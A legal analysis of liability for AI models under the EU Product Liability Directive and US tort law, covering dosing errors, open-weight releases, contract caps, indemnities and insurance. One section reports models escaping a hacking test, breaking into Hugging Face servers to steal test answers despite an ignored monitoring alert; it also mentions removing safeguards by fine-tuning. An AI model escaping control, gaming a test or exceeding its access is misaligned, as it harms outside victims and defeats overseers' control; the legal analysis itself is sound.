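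In one version, the base model is at fault. The expert gets a dangerous dose in 41 answers with the deployer's prompt and in 40 without it, so the prompt makes almost no difference. In the other version, the developer supplied a check that blocks any dose above the official maximum and switched it on by default, but the deployer turned it off because specialists complained about blocked answers. A dangerous dose appears in 40 of the 1,000 answers with the check off and in none with it on.

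| | The base model gives wrong doses | The deployer removed the check |
|---|---|---|
| EU: patient against deployer | The assistant was defective, which the court can presume from an obvious overdose | The same |
| EU: patient against developer | The model was defective and made the assistant defective | The model was defective even though it came with a working check |
| EU: developer's defence | The app's design or the deployer's instructions caused the defect, which the expert's test contradicts | The check would have blocked this dose, and the deployer turned it off |
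| US: patient against developer | The model is a product and had a defect, or the developer was careless | The developer substantially participated in the app's design, or was careless in letting customers remove the check |
| US: developer's defence | The model is a service, or the tests it ran were reasonable | It supplied a sound component and had no part in removing the check |

When the base model is at fault, the European patient recovers the full €200,000. How the firms share the loss depends partly on whom she claims from first. If she collects everything from the developer, it bears the full €200,000 and has no recourse, because the fault was entirely its own. If she takes €50,000 from the deployer and €150,000 from the developer, the deployer can recover only €12,000 from the developer under the contractual cap. The developer then bears €162,000, and the deployer, which was not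 at fault, bears €38,000.

If an American court accepts her claim, the jury might assign 80% of the fault to the developer and 20% to the deployer for releasing the app without testing it. Even if each firm owes only its own share, she is fully compensated, because the developer pays €160,000 and the deployer can afford its €40,000.

Removing the check changes the result. If the developer proves its defence under Article 11(1)(f), the European patient wins against the deployer but collects only €50,000 of her €200,000. Her best reply is that a model with a 4% rate of dangerous answers is defective in itself, and that a developer selling to medical apps should not let customers switch off the only protection with one setting. This reply is stronger if the developer's own documentation explained how to switch it off, and weaker if the deployer had to ignore a clear warning to do so.

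The American patient faces a similar problem unless she can show that the developer took part in the decision, for example that its engineers recommended turning off the check to speed up the app. If a jury finds the developer 10% at fault for making the check too easy to remove, a court that applies joint and several liability can order it to pay the full €200,000. In a state where each firm owes only its share, the developer pays €20,000 and the patient receives €70,000 in total. The finding against the developer can therefore add €150,000 to her compensation in one state and €20,000 in another.

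### Whether a general-purpose model can be defective

Developers have a broader argument that would apply to both versions. A general-purpose model writes poems, corrects code and answers questions about drugs, so its developer cannot know which safeguards each use requires. The deployer chose the use, knows the patients and can add the necessary checks. On this view, the developer should be no more liable than a steelmaker whose steel went into a badly designed ladder that collapsed.

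The comparison is partly persuasive, because what counts as safe depends on the use. An answer that is harmless in a novel may kill someone if a pharmacy relies on it. If developers were liable for every application, they might refuse to serve small medical firms or insist on approving each app. Under the American rule, approving an app would make them participants in its design.

But a hosted model, unlike steel, can change after delivery. It produces each answer on the developer's servers when the patient asks, and the developer can alter its behaviour for every customer overnight. The developer also sees errors across many apps that no single deployer could recognise as a pattern. The Directive's rules on updates and unexpected behaviour support this argument. Even raw materials can be defective components under Article 4, so distance from the final use does not by itself exclude liability.

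The kind of error probably matters more than the number of possible uses. Confusing micrograms with milligrams is wrong in any use, so the developer cannot blame the deployer's choice of use for it. Failing to follow one hospital's special protocol for kidney patients is different, because only the deployer knew the protocol and the public could not expect a general model to follow it. In cases between these two, a court can look at how the developer sold the model, since a developer that advertises its model's performance on medical examinations has also chosen medicine as a use.

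The argument from control is strongest when the developer supplies the model through an API, and much weaker when the model runs on a dispenser's chip that the developer cannot reach. The developer would still be liable for a unit error already in the model at delivery. But if researchers discover a new danger two years later, only the device maker can install the correction, so the patient's claim over the missing update should be against that maker.

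## Assigning responsibility for open weights and for models used only by their developer

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a deployer can build on the model without buying it or contacting the developer. A developer that uses a model only for its own work does not supply it to anyone. Neither arrangement involves a sale, and product liability law developed around sales. An injured person must therefore show that something else counts as a sale, or rely on other rules.

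### The Directive's exclusion for open-source software

Article 2(2) of the European Union's Directive excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial ...". The exclusion is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to Recital 14, which describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve. Uploading such software to an open repository does not by itself put it on the market, and non-profit organisations normally fall within the exclusion.

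Under the same recital, supply is commercial if the developer charges a price, or if it asks for personal data and uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. For example, a developer might require users to enter an email address and employer before downloading a model. The release can stay non-commercial if the developer uses these details only to fix security problems, but the Directive applies if its sales team uses them to call users.

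Under Recital 15, a firm that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, and the non-commercial developer is not. If a university publishes a dosing model and the deployer puts it in a paid app, the patient can claim only against the deployer. The deployer has €50,000 and no negotiated contract under which to recover another €12,000, so €150,000 of the patient's €200,000 loss goes uncompensated.

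*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the Directive as applying fully when a firm integrates open weights into a revenue-generating product. That is true of the product, but recital 15 still protects a non-commercial developer of the model inside it. The paper also predicts that platforms that host models will face liability. A platform that only stores files is at less risk than this suggests, because it is liable only in the same limited circumstances as an app store.

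### Free weights that support a paid cloud

Suppose a large company charges nothing for the weights of its dosing model but earns money when people rent its servers to run it. Releasing the weights may still count as commercial supply, which can be free of charge. Recital 14 mentions prices and personal data as clear signs of commercial supply but does not state that they are the only ones.

The company can respond by citing the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted on the same day as the Directive. Its recitals list an intention to monetise, for instance through a platform that sells other services, as a sign of commercial activity. The Directive's recitals do not, and the company can argue that the legislators left it out on purpose. The patient can reply that both laws use the same phrase, and that a release that is commercial under the security rules should also be commercial under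 the compensation rules. Her argument is strong if the download page has a button that starts the model on the company's cloud, but weaker if the model is a small research model unrelated to anything the company sells.

The words "developed or supplied" cause another difficulty. Read literally, they exclude a model that a volunteer wrote at home and a company now sells, because the volunteer developed it outside commerce. Recital 14 supports the opposite reading, since under it the Directive applies to supply for a price. It makes more sense to look at the particular act of supply that led to the injury.

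The Directive does not clearly settle who must prove whether a release was commercial. A claimant normally has to show that a law covers her case. But recital 14 treats non-commercial software as never having been placed on the market, and under Article 11(1)(a) the manufacturer must prove that it did not place its product there. It is fairer to make the developer prove that a release was non-commercial, because the developer has the business plans.

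| Release | Probably commercial? | Whom the patient can claim against |
|---|---|---|
| A university posts weights under an open licence | No | The deployer |
| A company charges for the download | Yes | The deployer and the company |
| A company uses downloaders' details for marketing | Yes | The deployer and the company |
| A company gives weights away to attract cloud customers | Arguable, but more likely yes | The deployer and probably the company |
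| A hobbyist posts a fine-tuned copy of a company's model | No, for the hobbyist | The deployer, and the company if its own release was commercial and already defective |

American law is clearer about the company with the cloud business. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products liability treats firms as distributors if they provide products to promote either the products' use or "some other commercial activity". A company whose free weights bring in cloud customers fits that description well, at least in a court that accepts software as a product.

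### Licences that restrict use

Many developers publish weights but limit what people may do with them. Meta's Llama licences, for example, banned certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. A model under such a licence does not match recital 14's description, because not everyone is free to run it.

The AI Act has its own exception for open-source models. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which looked at references to the Act on Hugging Face, posting a model there is not enough to qualify. Its licence must allow unrestricted use and modification, and its publisher must disclose information about its training and architecture. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) adds that the exception does not cover high-risk systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Directive's exclusion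 has no such limit, so a university's free dosing model stays outside the Directive however dangerous its errors are.

A restrictive licence has a limited effect on compensation claims. Suppose a hospital researcher posts a model free of charge "for research only". The licence is not open, but the researcher has not supplied the model commercially and can still use the defence in Article 11(1)(a). The researcher loses only the reassurance that uploading to a repository is legally harmless. A court should be slow to give the licence more weight than that, because doing so would leave a developer that bans medical use for safety reasons worse off than one that allows all uses.

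### Whether a file of weights is a product

A commercial developer could argue that weights are not a product, because recital 13 excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". A weights file contains billions of numbers and does nothing until another program loads it.

The comparison with source code is not very convincing. Programmers write source code in a language that other people can read and learn from. Training produces weights from code and data, much as a compiler turns source code into a working program. The weights determine every dose the assistant gives, but nobody can read a dose in them. A model without an application may not be a complete AI system, but once the deployer loads the weights into its app, they are a component of that app.

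This analysis could cause another problem for developers that publish only their weights. If weights are like a compiled program, their source is the training code and data, which many developers keep secret. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires the code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. A court that followed this definition would treat a weights-only release as software but not as open-source software. The non-commercial developer would again have to rely on Article 11(1)(a).

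In the United States, a developer may also claim that publishing weights is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Weights are more like the DVD program than the encryption code, since people download them to run them.

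### Defences and updates after release

A developer that releases weights commercially can benefit from losing control of the model, because both the defect test and the development-risk defence depend on when that control ended. In the earlier example, researchers publish a way to find unit errors in March 2028, three months before the patient's injury. This weakens the defence for a developer that still hosts the model. A developer that published the weights in January 2027 can argue that its control ended then, before the method was published, which could reduce what it owes the patient from €200,000 to nothing.

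The argument depends on what counts as control. If the ability to supply updates is always enough, the developer of an open-weight model keeps control for as long as it can publish a corrected version. On a narrower reading, control means the power to change the copy that injured the patient, and the developer does not have that power.

The narrower reading fits the facts better, but it lets a developer ignore a fatal error it learns about. A court could reasonably hold the developer responsible for failing to publish a correction and a warning, but not for deployers that ignored them. Even a quick correction may not help a deployer that fine-tuned the January version, because the deployer would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights and test the result.

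Open release also makes evidence easier to get, because anyone can keep the exact file. The patient's expert can ask the original model her question thousands of times without a disclosure order. The developer can run the same test to show that a deployer's fine-tuning introduced the error. With a hosted model, both sides depend on the developer having kept the old version.

### Negligent release and misuse in American law

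In an American negligence claim, the patient could argue that the developer was careless to publish the model without testing its doses, especially if the developer had advertised the model's medical knowledge. The deployer's failure to test the app would not necessarily excuse the developer, because developers can foresee that some deployers will skip testing.

A claim against the developer is much harder to win when someone misuses the model deliberately. Suppose someone removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning and uses it to break into a clinic's computers. The attacker is unlikely to pay, so the clinic sues the developer. The developer replies that the attacker's crime was the real cause of the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the same defence for a developer whose user jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards). It adds that harm by autonomous agents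 may be hard to foresee, although developers may still owe a duty to outsiders.

Under the Restatements, a third party's crime does not excuse the defendant if the defendant's conduct was careless because that crime was likely. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers chasing him forced another driver off the road and killed him, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the Third Circuit held that fertiliser makers were not liable for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The plaintiff had argued that the companies could have made their fertiliser harder to detonate, but the bombers had mixed it with other ingredients to make the bomb.

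A general-purpose model that someone has retrained to attack computers looks more like the fertiliser. The comparison with the radio station becomes stronger if the developer knew that the model was unusually good at breaking into computers and that a few hours of fine-tuning would remove its safeguards. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because the station had encouraged people to race and few developers encourage crime.

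A court can decide whether the release was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the formula P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the loss and B is the burden of the precaution, but notes that scholars dispute it. Suppose that testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning and fixing the weaknesses found costs €300,000 and cuts the chance of a €20 million loss from 4% to 1%. The work prevents an average loss of €600,000, so skipping it is careless under the formula. Because nobody can recall published weights, the calculation must include all the years in which copies remain in use.

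The same paper discusses the English *Bolam* rule, which protects professionals who follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, as long as the practice is logically defensible. Outside fields such as medicine, American courts usually treat industry practice only as evidence of reasonable care, so even if every open developer skipped the €300,000 test, a jury could still find them all careless.

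The clinic must also show that this release made a difference. If five other models of similar ability were free to download that week, the developer will argue that the attacker would have used one of those instead. This argument is reasonable if the other developers had been careful and the risk remained anyway, but less so if all six were careless, because each could then escape liability by citing the other five.

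### Whether to shield open developers

Supporters of a liability shield argue that the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor users, withdraw the model or collect a few cents per question to pay for injuries. Unlimited liability might stop it from publishing, which would also deprive security teams of models they can run themselves. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their safety filters blocked the material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data in-house.

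*The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Wong's 2025 analysis for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed liability shields that vary with a model's risk. Developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, would get broad protection against claims over third-party misuse. The proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose weights, because the same model can be used to tutor a child in chemistry and to recommend a drug dose.

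Those who favour strict liability point out that the victim had no part in the decision to publish the model and usually cannot collect damages from the person who misused it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI's complexity can make the facts too unclear for a claimant to prove negligence, and it regards liability without proof of fault as a workable alternative. Such liability would also make a developer consider, before taking an irreversible step, harms that no test could have found.

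Strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for harm from other people's crimes, even if it had taken reasonable care. American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but mainly on the firm that carries them out. Courts have generally refused to extend it to companies whose guns or chemicals others misused.

Protecting open developers from strict liability is easier to justify than protecting them from negligence claims. A developer that has done the €300,000 of work can do little more to prevent misuse except not publish. If the protection also covers negligence, the developer has much less reason to do that work. A narrow protection for non-commercial research would preserve much of the scientific benefit without covering a company that publishes weights to win cloud customers.

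### The break-in at Hugging Face

A developer that never releases a model keeps full control of it, but the model can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to measure the models' full abilities.

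*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the damage described in OpenAI's later technical report. AI agents running on the models executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, accessed credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

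OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. The break-in happened two weeks later, on 11–13 July, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

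Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source. OpenAI says its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face was already containing the damage by the time the two teams spoke.

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that instead of suing, he asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full transparency. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys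 general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in August to keep all material about the intrusion. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the lawsuit on 29 September. It alleges that about 700 agents took part in the hack and that OpenAI broke California's computer-access law. LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which does not allow private plaintiffs to recover damages, and seeks only an injunction. Constantin reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to dealing with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which lends this one some support. But even a complete victory would not decide how much a developer owes someone harmed by a model it uses only internally.

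### Internal use under the Directive

The Directive could cover a model that nobody has bought because of two phrases in Article 4. Manufacturers include firms that develop a product "for their own use". A firm puts a product into service when it first uses the product in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before.

The staff clinic from the medication case fits these definitions well. If the developer runs the clinic in Munich as part of its business and its unreleased assistant gives a visiting contractor the wrong dose, the developer has used its own product commercially in the Union. The contractor is a natural person with a physical injury, so he could claim the full €200,000 without proving negligence, which he would probably have to prove in an American court.

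The Hugging Face incident fits much less well. If OpenAI ran the test entirely in the United States, it did not first use the prototype in the Union, even if some of the affected servers were there. It could also argue that testing an unfinished model is not yet use. The AI Act supports that view because it defines putting into service by reference to a system's intended purpose. The Directive's definition, however, does not mention purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol raises a slightly different question. If a developer has already placed a model on the EU market, the claimant can rely on that, but the developer may reply that a version with its filters switched off is a different product.

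Even if a court accepted that OpenAI had put the models into service, Hugging Face could recover nothing under the Directive because it is a company. A private user might have a claim if the agents had destroyed their files, but not if the agents had only copied them.

### Negligence claims over internal use

Negligence suits internal use better than rules that depend on supply, because it concerns how the developer ran the test. The computer-access law that LASST relies on lets a computer's owner claim damages only if the access was knowing. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would only have to show that a reasonable company would have prevented the break-in.

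The facts that matter are mostly decisions by staff, who chose to switch off the filters, designed the isolation around the test and let it continue after the June alert. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face would argue that pausing one test for two weeks would have caused far less loss than an intrusion into 41 servers.

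OpenAI would answer that hindsight is the wrong standard, that it had isolated the test and that the models escaped through a flaw nobody had known about. It could add that Hugging Face's own security weaknesses contributed, which might reduce the damages. But a California law, AB 316, would bar it from arguing that the models caused the harm autonomously. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness and causation. OpenAI would not be automatically liable for its AI agents in the way an employer is for its employees, because a computer program is not an agent in the legal sense.

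Hugging Face would also have to show that its loss was not purely economic. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, so it could argue that the agents had damaged its property and that the staff time spent on repairs followed from that damage. Claiming for the copied code would be harder because Hugging Face still has it.

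The next victim may find it easier to prove carelessness. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but Sabin notes that within weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. A developer that runs such a test now would find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. The victim would still need the developer's internal records to show what its staff knew, unless legislators adopt one of the strict liability bills drafted after the incident.

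## Checking what contracts and insurance can shift

The €12,000 cap in the medication case can leave the deployer with most of the €200,000 loss even if the developer's model caused the injury. The contract has much less effect on the patient, because she either never saw it or tapped "accept" on terms that a court may refuse to enforce against her.

### The clauses that move a loss

An "as is" disclaimer removes promises about quality, while a liability cap limits what a firm pays once it is liable. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement contains both. OpenAI promises only that its services will broadly match their documentation, and each party's total liability cannot exceed what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. Under such a clause, a €12,000 cap means the deployer pays about €1,000 a month. If the overdose had happened after the first month, the deployer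 could have recovered only about €1,000.

The €12,000 is a maximum, and the deployer might recover less. The agreement also excludes consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a breach, and the developer could argue that the deployer's payment to a patient is such a loss. Neither the cap nor the exclusion applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the deployer might recover everything if it proves that the developer knew about the unit error and ignored it. OpenAI accepts no liability for features it labels "beta".

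An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses when an outsider makes a claim. Developers mostly offer indemnities for intellectual property claims, and these do not help a deployer whose patient is injured. Google Cloud, for example, promises to cover outsiders' intellectual property claims over both its training data and its models' output. According to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, Google's indemnity for output extends only to paid use.

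Customers' indemnities to developers can be much broader. OpenAI's business customers must cover outsiders' claims related to the customers' own applications, such as the patient's claim. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the deployer could owe the developer €200,000 plus legal fees but recover at most €12,000 from it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cover claims related to prohibited uses or to the inputs they and their users provide. This indemnity is narrower, but a patient's question is an input, and the developer could argue that a claim about the answer relates to the question. American courts often refuse to make one firm pay for another's negligence unless the indemnity clearly covers it, so neither clause is certain to shift a loss that the model caused.

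A developer can also point to its use restrictions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk activities to AI agents in October 2026. A deployer that breaks a restriction may owe the developer an indemnity. But a restriction is less convincing if the developer also sells to the industry concerned. For example, OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. Its users must exercise independent professional judgement, but OpenAI could hardly argue that medical use was unforeseeable.

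Arbitration clauses move a dispute from court to a private arbitrator. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, require arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. They also prohibit class actions. If 25 or more users with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50. Arbitration does not reduce what the developer owes a patient, but it removes the jury and usually produces no public ruling that later patients could cite.

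The caps for individuals are tiny compared with the cost of a serious injury. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's terms and $120 under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

| Terms | Cap on the developer's liability | What the developer's indemnity covers | What the customer's indemnity covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (1 January 2026) | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Nothing | Outsiders' claims, but only if the user is a business |
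| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' payments | Intellectual property claims | Claims over the customer's applications, content and misuse |
| Anthropic, individuals (8 October 2025) | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Nothing | Claims arising from almost any use |
| Anthropic, businesses (undated) | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | Claims over inputs and misuse |

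Cohere, another model developer, also caps its liability to business customers at twelve months' fees, according to ConductAtlas.

A customer with bargaining power can get better terms. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. This version keeps the twelve-month cap but lifts it for death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence, and it omits the customer's indemnity. Bargaining power only partly explains these terms, because federal law restricts agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. If the deployer in the medication case had these terms and proved that the developer was negligent, it might recover €200,000 instead of €12,000.

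### What terms can do to an injured person

Article 15 of the European Union's Directive prevents contracts and national law from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person. The deployer's €12,000 cap therefore does not limit the patient's claim against the developer. If she used the developer's own app, a $100 cap in its terms would not limit her claim either.

Recital 56, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, also rules out national ceilings on liability. Germany's old act capped liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million. If a faulty update injured 1,000 patients, each with a loss of €200,000, they would receive only €85,000 each under that cap. Under the new rules, each could recover the full €200,000 if the developer could pay the total of €200 million.

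People in Europe often agree to different terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. ConductAtlas records the $100 or twelve-month cap in an addendum for business users.

Article 15 may leave a gap when the user and the injured person are different people. If a parent asks the developer's app about a child's dose and the child is injured, the child can claim €200,000 from the developer, whatever terms the parent accepted. Under an indemnity as broad as the one in Anthropic's consumer terms, the developer could then ask the parent to repay the money. Article 15 does not clearly prevent this, because the parent is not the injured person, but EU rules on unfair consumer terms probably would.

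In American law, the effect of a disclaimer depends partly on whether the AI is a product. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products liability, disclaimers and waivers do not reduce a claim for injury caused by a new product. The rule reflects decisions such as *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), in which a woman was injured when the steering failed in a car her husband had just bought. The sales contract limited the maker's responsibility to replacing defective parts, but the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce the limit and allowed her claim even though she had not signed the contract. Hyperdimensional describes how courts stopped enforcing such disclaimers for physical goods but largely kept enforcing them for software.

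If the medication assistant is a service, an injured user has to bring a negligence claim, and states differ on whether a standard-form contract can limit that claim. OpenAI's terms choose California law, which is fairly favourable to patients. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from negligence claims that a patient had signed when he entered hospital. The court considered, among other things, the public importance of the service, the patient's weak bargaining position and his inability to pay more for protection. A medication app for the public has much in common with that hospital, unlike an app that writes poems. Courts in many states enforce releases for optional activities such as sports.

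A claim by someone outside the contract is simpler, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a pharmacist uses the assistant and gives a customer the wrong dose, the pharmacist's terms with the developer do not cap the customer's claim. The position is less clear when a user dies, because American courts disagree about whether the user's arbitration clause binds relatives who sue for their own loss.

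Hyperdimensional's essay proposes giving contracts a larger role. AI systems would negotiate terms for each commercial use, including compensation for people outside the contract, and participating developers would be shielded from tort claims. A developer might offer a florist generous protection and a hospital much less. In reply, a reader points out that outsiders have no duty to accept such a bargain, and that leaving them with the loss is itself a policy choice. This objection is persuasive for injuries to outsiders, because a law that fixed their compensation in advance would not rest on their consent.

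### A licence that shapes the duty of care

A contract can still affect a claim by someone who is not a party to it, by showing which firm agreed to do which job. In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court considered a claim over the death of a patient whose clinic had used HeartWise's software for preventing heart disease. The licence, to which the patient was not a party, left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that the court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care on those issues, which helped to defeat the negligence claim.

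Developers of general-purpose models can cite similar wording. OpenAI and Anthropic make business customers responsible for evaluating whether the output suits their use. If the medication assistant's developer has the same term, it will argue that checking doses was the deployer's job.

The comparison works well for the telephone pharmacy, where a pharmacist approves every answer. It is much weaker for an app that sends doses straight to patients, because no professional checks the doses first, and the developer may know that. The holding also concerned interpretation and diagnosis, whereas a patient who alleges that the model converted micrograms wrongly is complaining about a task that only the software performed.

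If one sentence in a licence could always end the developer's duty, the patient would often have a negligence claim only against a deployer that cannot pay. A court can avoid that result by asking who checked the doses and whether the developer had reason to believe anyone would. The licence would then be evidence of how the work was divided, and a developer could strengthen that evidence by requiring deployers to prove that they have a pharmacist.

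### Recourse and the rule for small software firms

Whether the €12,000 cap limits the deployer's recourse against the developer depends on the cap's wording. OpenAI's clause limits liability "under the agreement", so a deployer could argue that the cap doesn't apply to a statutory right of recourse. Anthropic's clause applies to damages related to the terms, including those based on negligence or strict product liability, so the same argument would be weaker.

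Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product has no right of recourse against that firm if it agreed to waive that right and the firm was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. The EU's general definition of a small enterprise is one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. If a 30-person developer obtains this waiver, the deployer recovers nothing instead of €12,000, but the patient can still claim the full €200,000 from the developer.

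The size test includes related companies, so a firm with 5,000 staff cannot qualify by putting its model in a 12-person subsidiary. Even a minority investor can push a developer over the limit, because the count usually includes a percentage of the investor's staff equal to its stake. If an investor with 1,000 employees owns 30% of a 30-person developer, the developer counts as having 330. A developer that later grows to 4,000 people keeps the waiver for the software it released while it was small.

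The Directive leaves open whether a larger developer may agree the same waiver, or a cap so low that it has almost the same effect. A deployer can argue that it may not, because Recital 54 presents the waiver as support for innovation by small software firms, and the legislators would hardly have needed a special rule if every firm could already obtain one. A large developer can answer that Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, that Article 15 protects only the injured person, and that, according to Recital 54, firms in some member states already used such agreements. On this reading, Article 12(2) would require every member state to honour small firms' waivers and leave other firms' waivers to national law.

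The developer's reading is better. The recital's justification for waivers is that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable to the victim anyway, which is true whatever the developer's size.

National law can still override a large developer's liability cap. German courts generally strike down standard terms that cap liability without an exception for gross negligence or bodily injury, even between businesses, and they void the whole clause rather than narrowing it. A deployer in Munich that accepted such terms under German law might not be bound by the cap. But Anthropic's terms specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for European business customers, so the deployer would first have to show that German rules apply.

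### Who ends up with the €200,000

The table assumes that the model caused the overdose, that the €12,000 cap is valid and that the patient can prove her claim against each firm she sues.

| Situation | Patient receives | Deployer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solvent deployer pays the patient | €200,000 | €188,000 | €12,000 |
| The developer pays, and a solvent deployer owes it a full indemnity | €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
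| The deployer has €50,000, and the patient cannot reach the developer | €50,000 | €50,000 | €0 |
| The deployer has €50,000, and the developer pays the patient and collects what it can under a full indemnity | €200,000 | €50,000 | €150,000 |

In the third situation, €150,000 remains unpaid. Any money the deployer recovers from the developer under the cap could reduce the shortfall, but if the deployer is insolvent, the patient may have to share the money with other creditors.

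When the deployer can pay, the contract only determines which firm bears the loss. But if the deployer has only €50,000, even an unlimited indemnity is worth no more than that to the developer. To make its indemnity worth something, a developer has to check its customers' finances or require them to buy insurance.

### Insurance and its exclusions

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too little money or insurance to pay the damages it owes. The deployer in the medication case is judgment-proof because it has only €50,000, but a liability policy that pays up to €1 million would change that. The insurer would compensate the patient and take over the deployer's claim against the developer. The same €12,000 limit would apply to that claim, so the insurer would probably pass the rest on through its premiums.

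The Directive does not require firms to buy insurance. Article 8(5) allows member states to use or create compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. If the deployer's policy contains an exclusion like Verisk's, the patient can again collect only €50,000 from the deployer. A small firm may not notice the clause until it makes a claim.

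Others sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. A policy that paid when a model's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, would suit a deployer whose assistant deteriorated after an update. It might pay nothing for a fatal error in units that occurs once in a million answers, because one error barely changes the average. For that, the deployer needs a policy that covers the injury regardless of the model's overall accuracy.

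The Directive can also expose gaps in older policies. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a German notice to insurance brokers reported on 1 December, warned that businesses could face new liability risks and gaps in cover from 9 December, and urged brokers to review existing policies. A pharmacy chain that counts as a manufacturer because its logo is on the assistant may be insured only as a retailer. A policy limited to bodily injury and physical property would not cover claims for destroyed private data.

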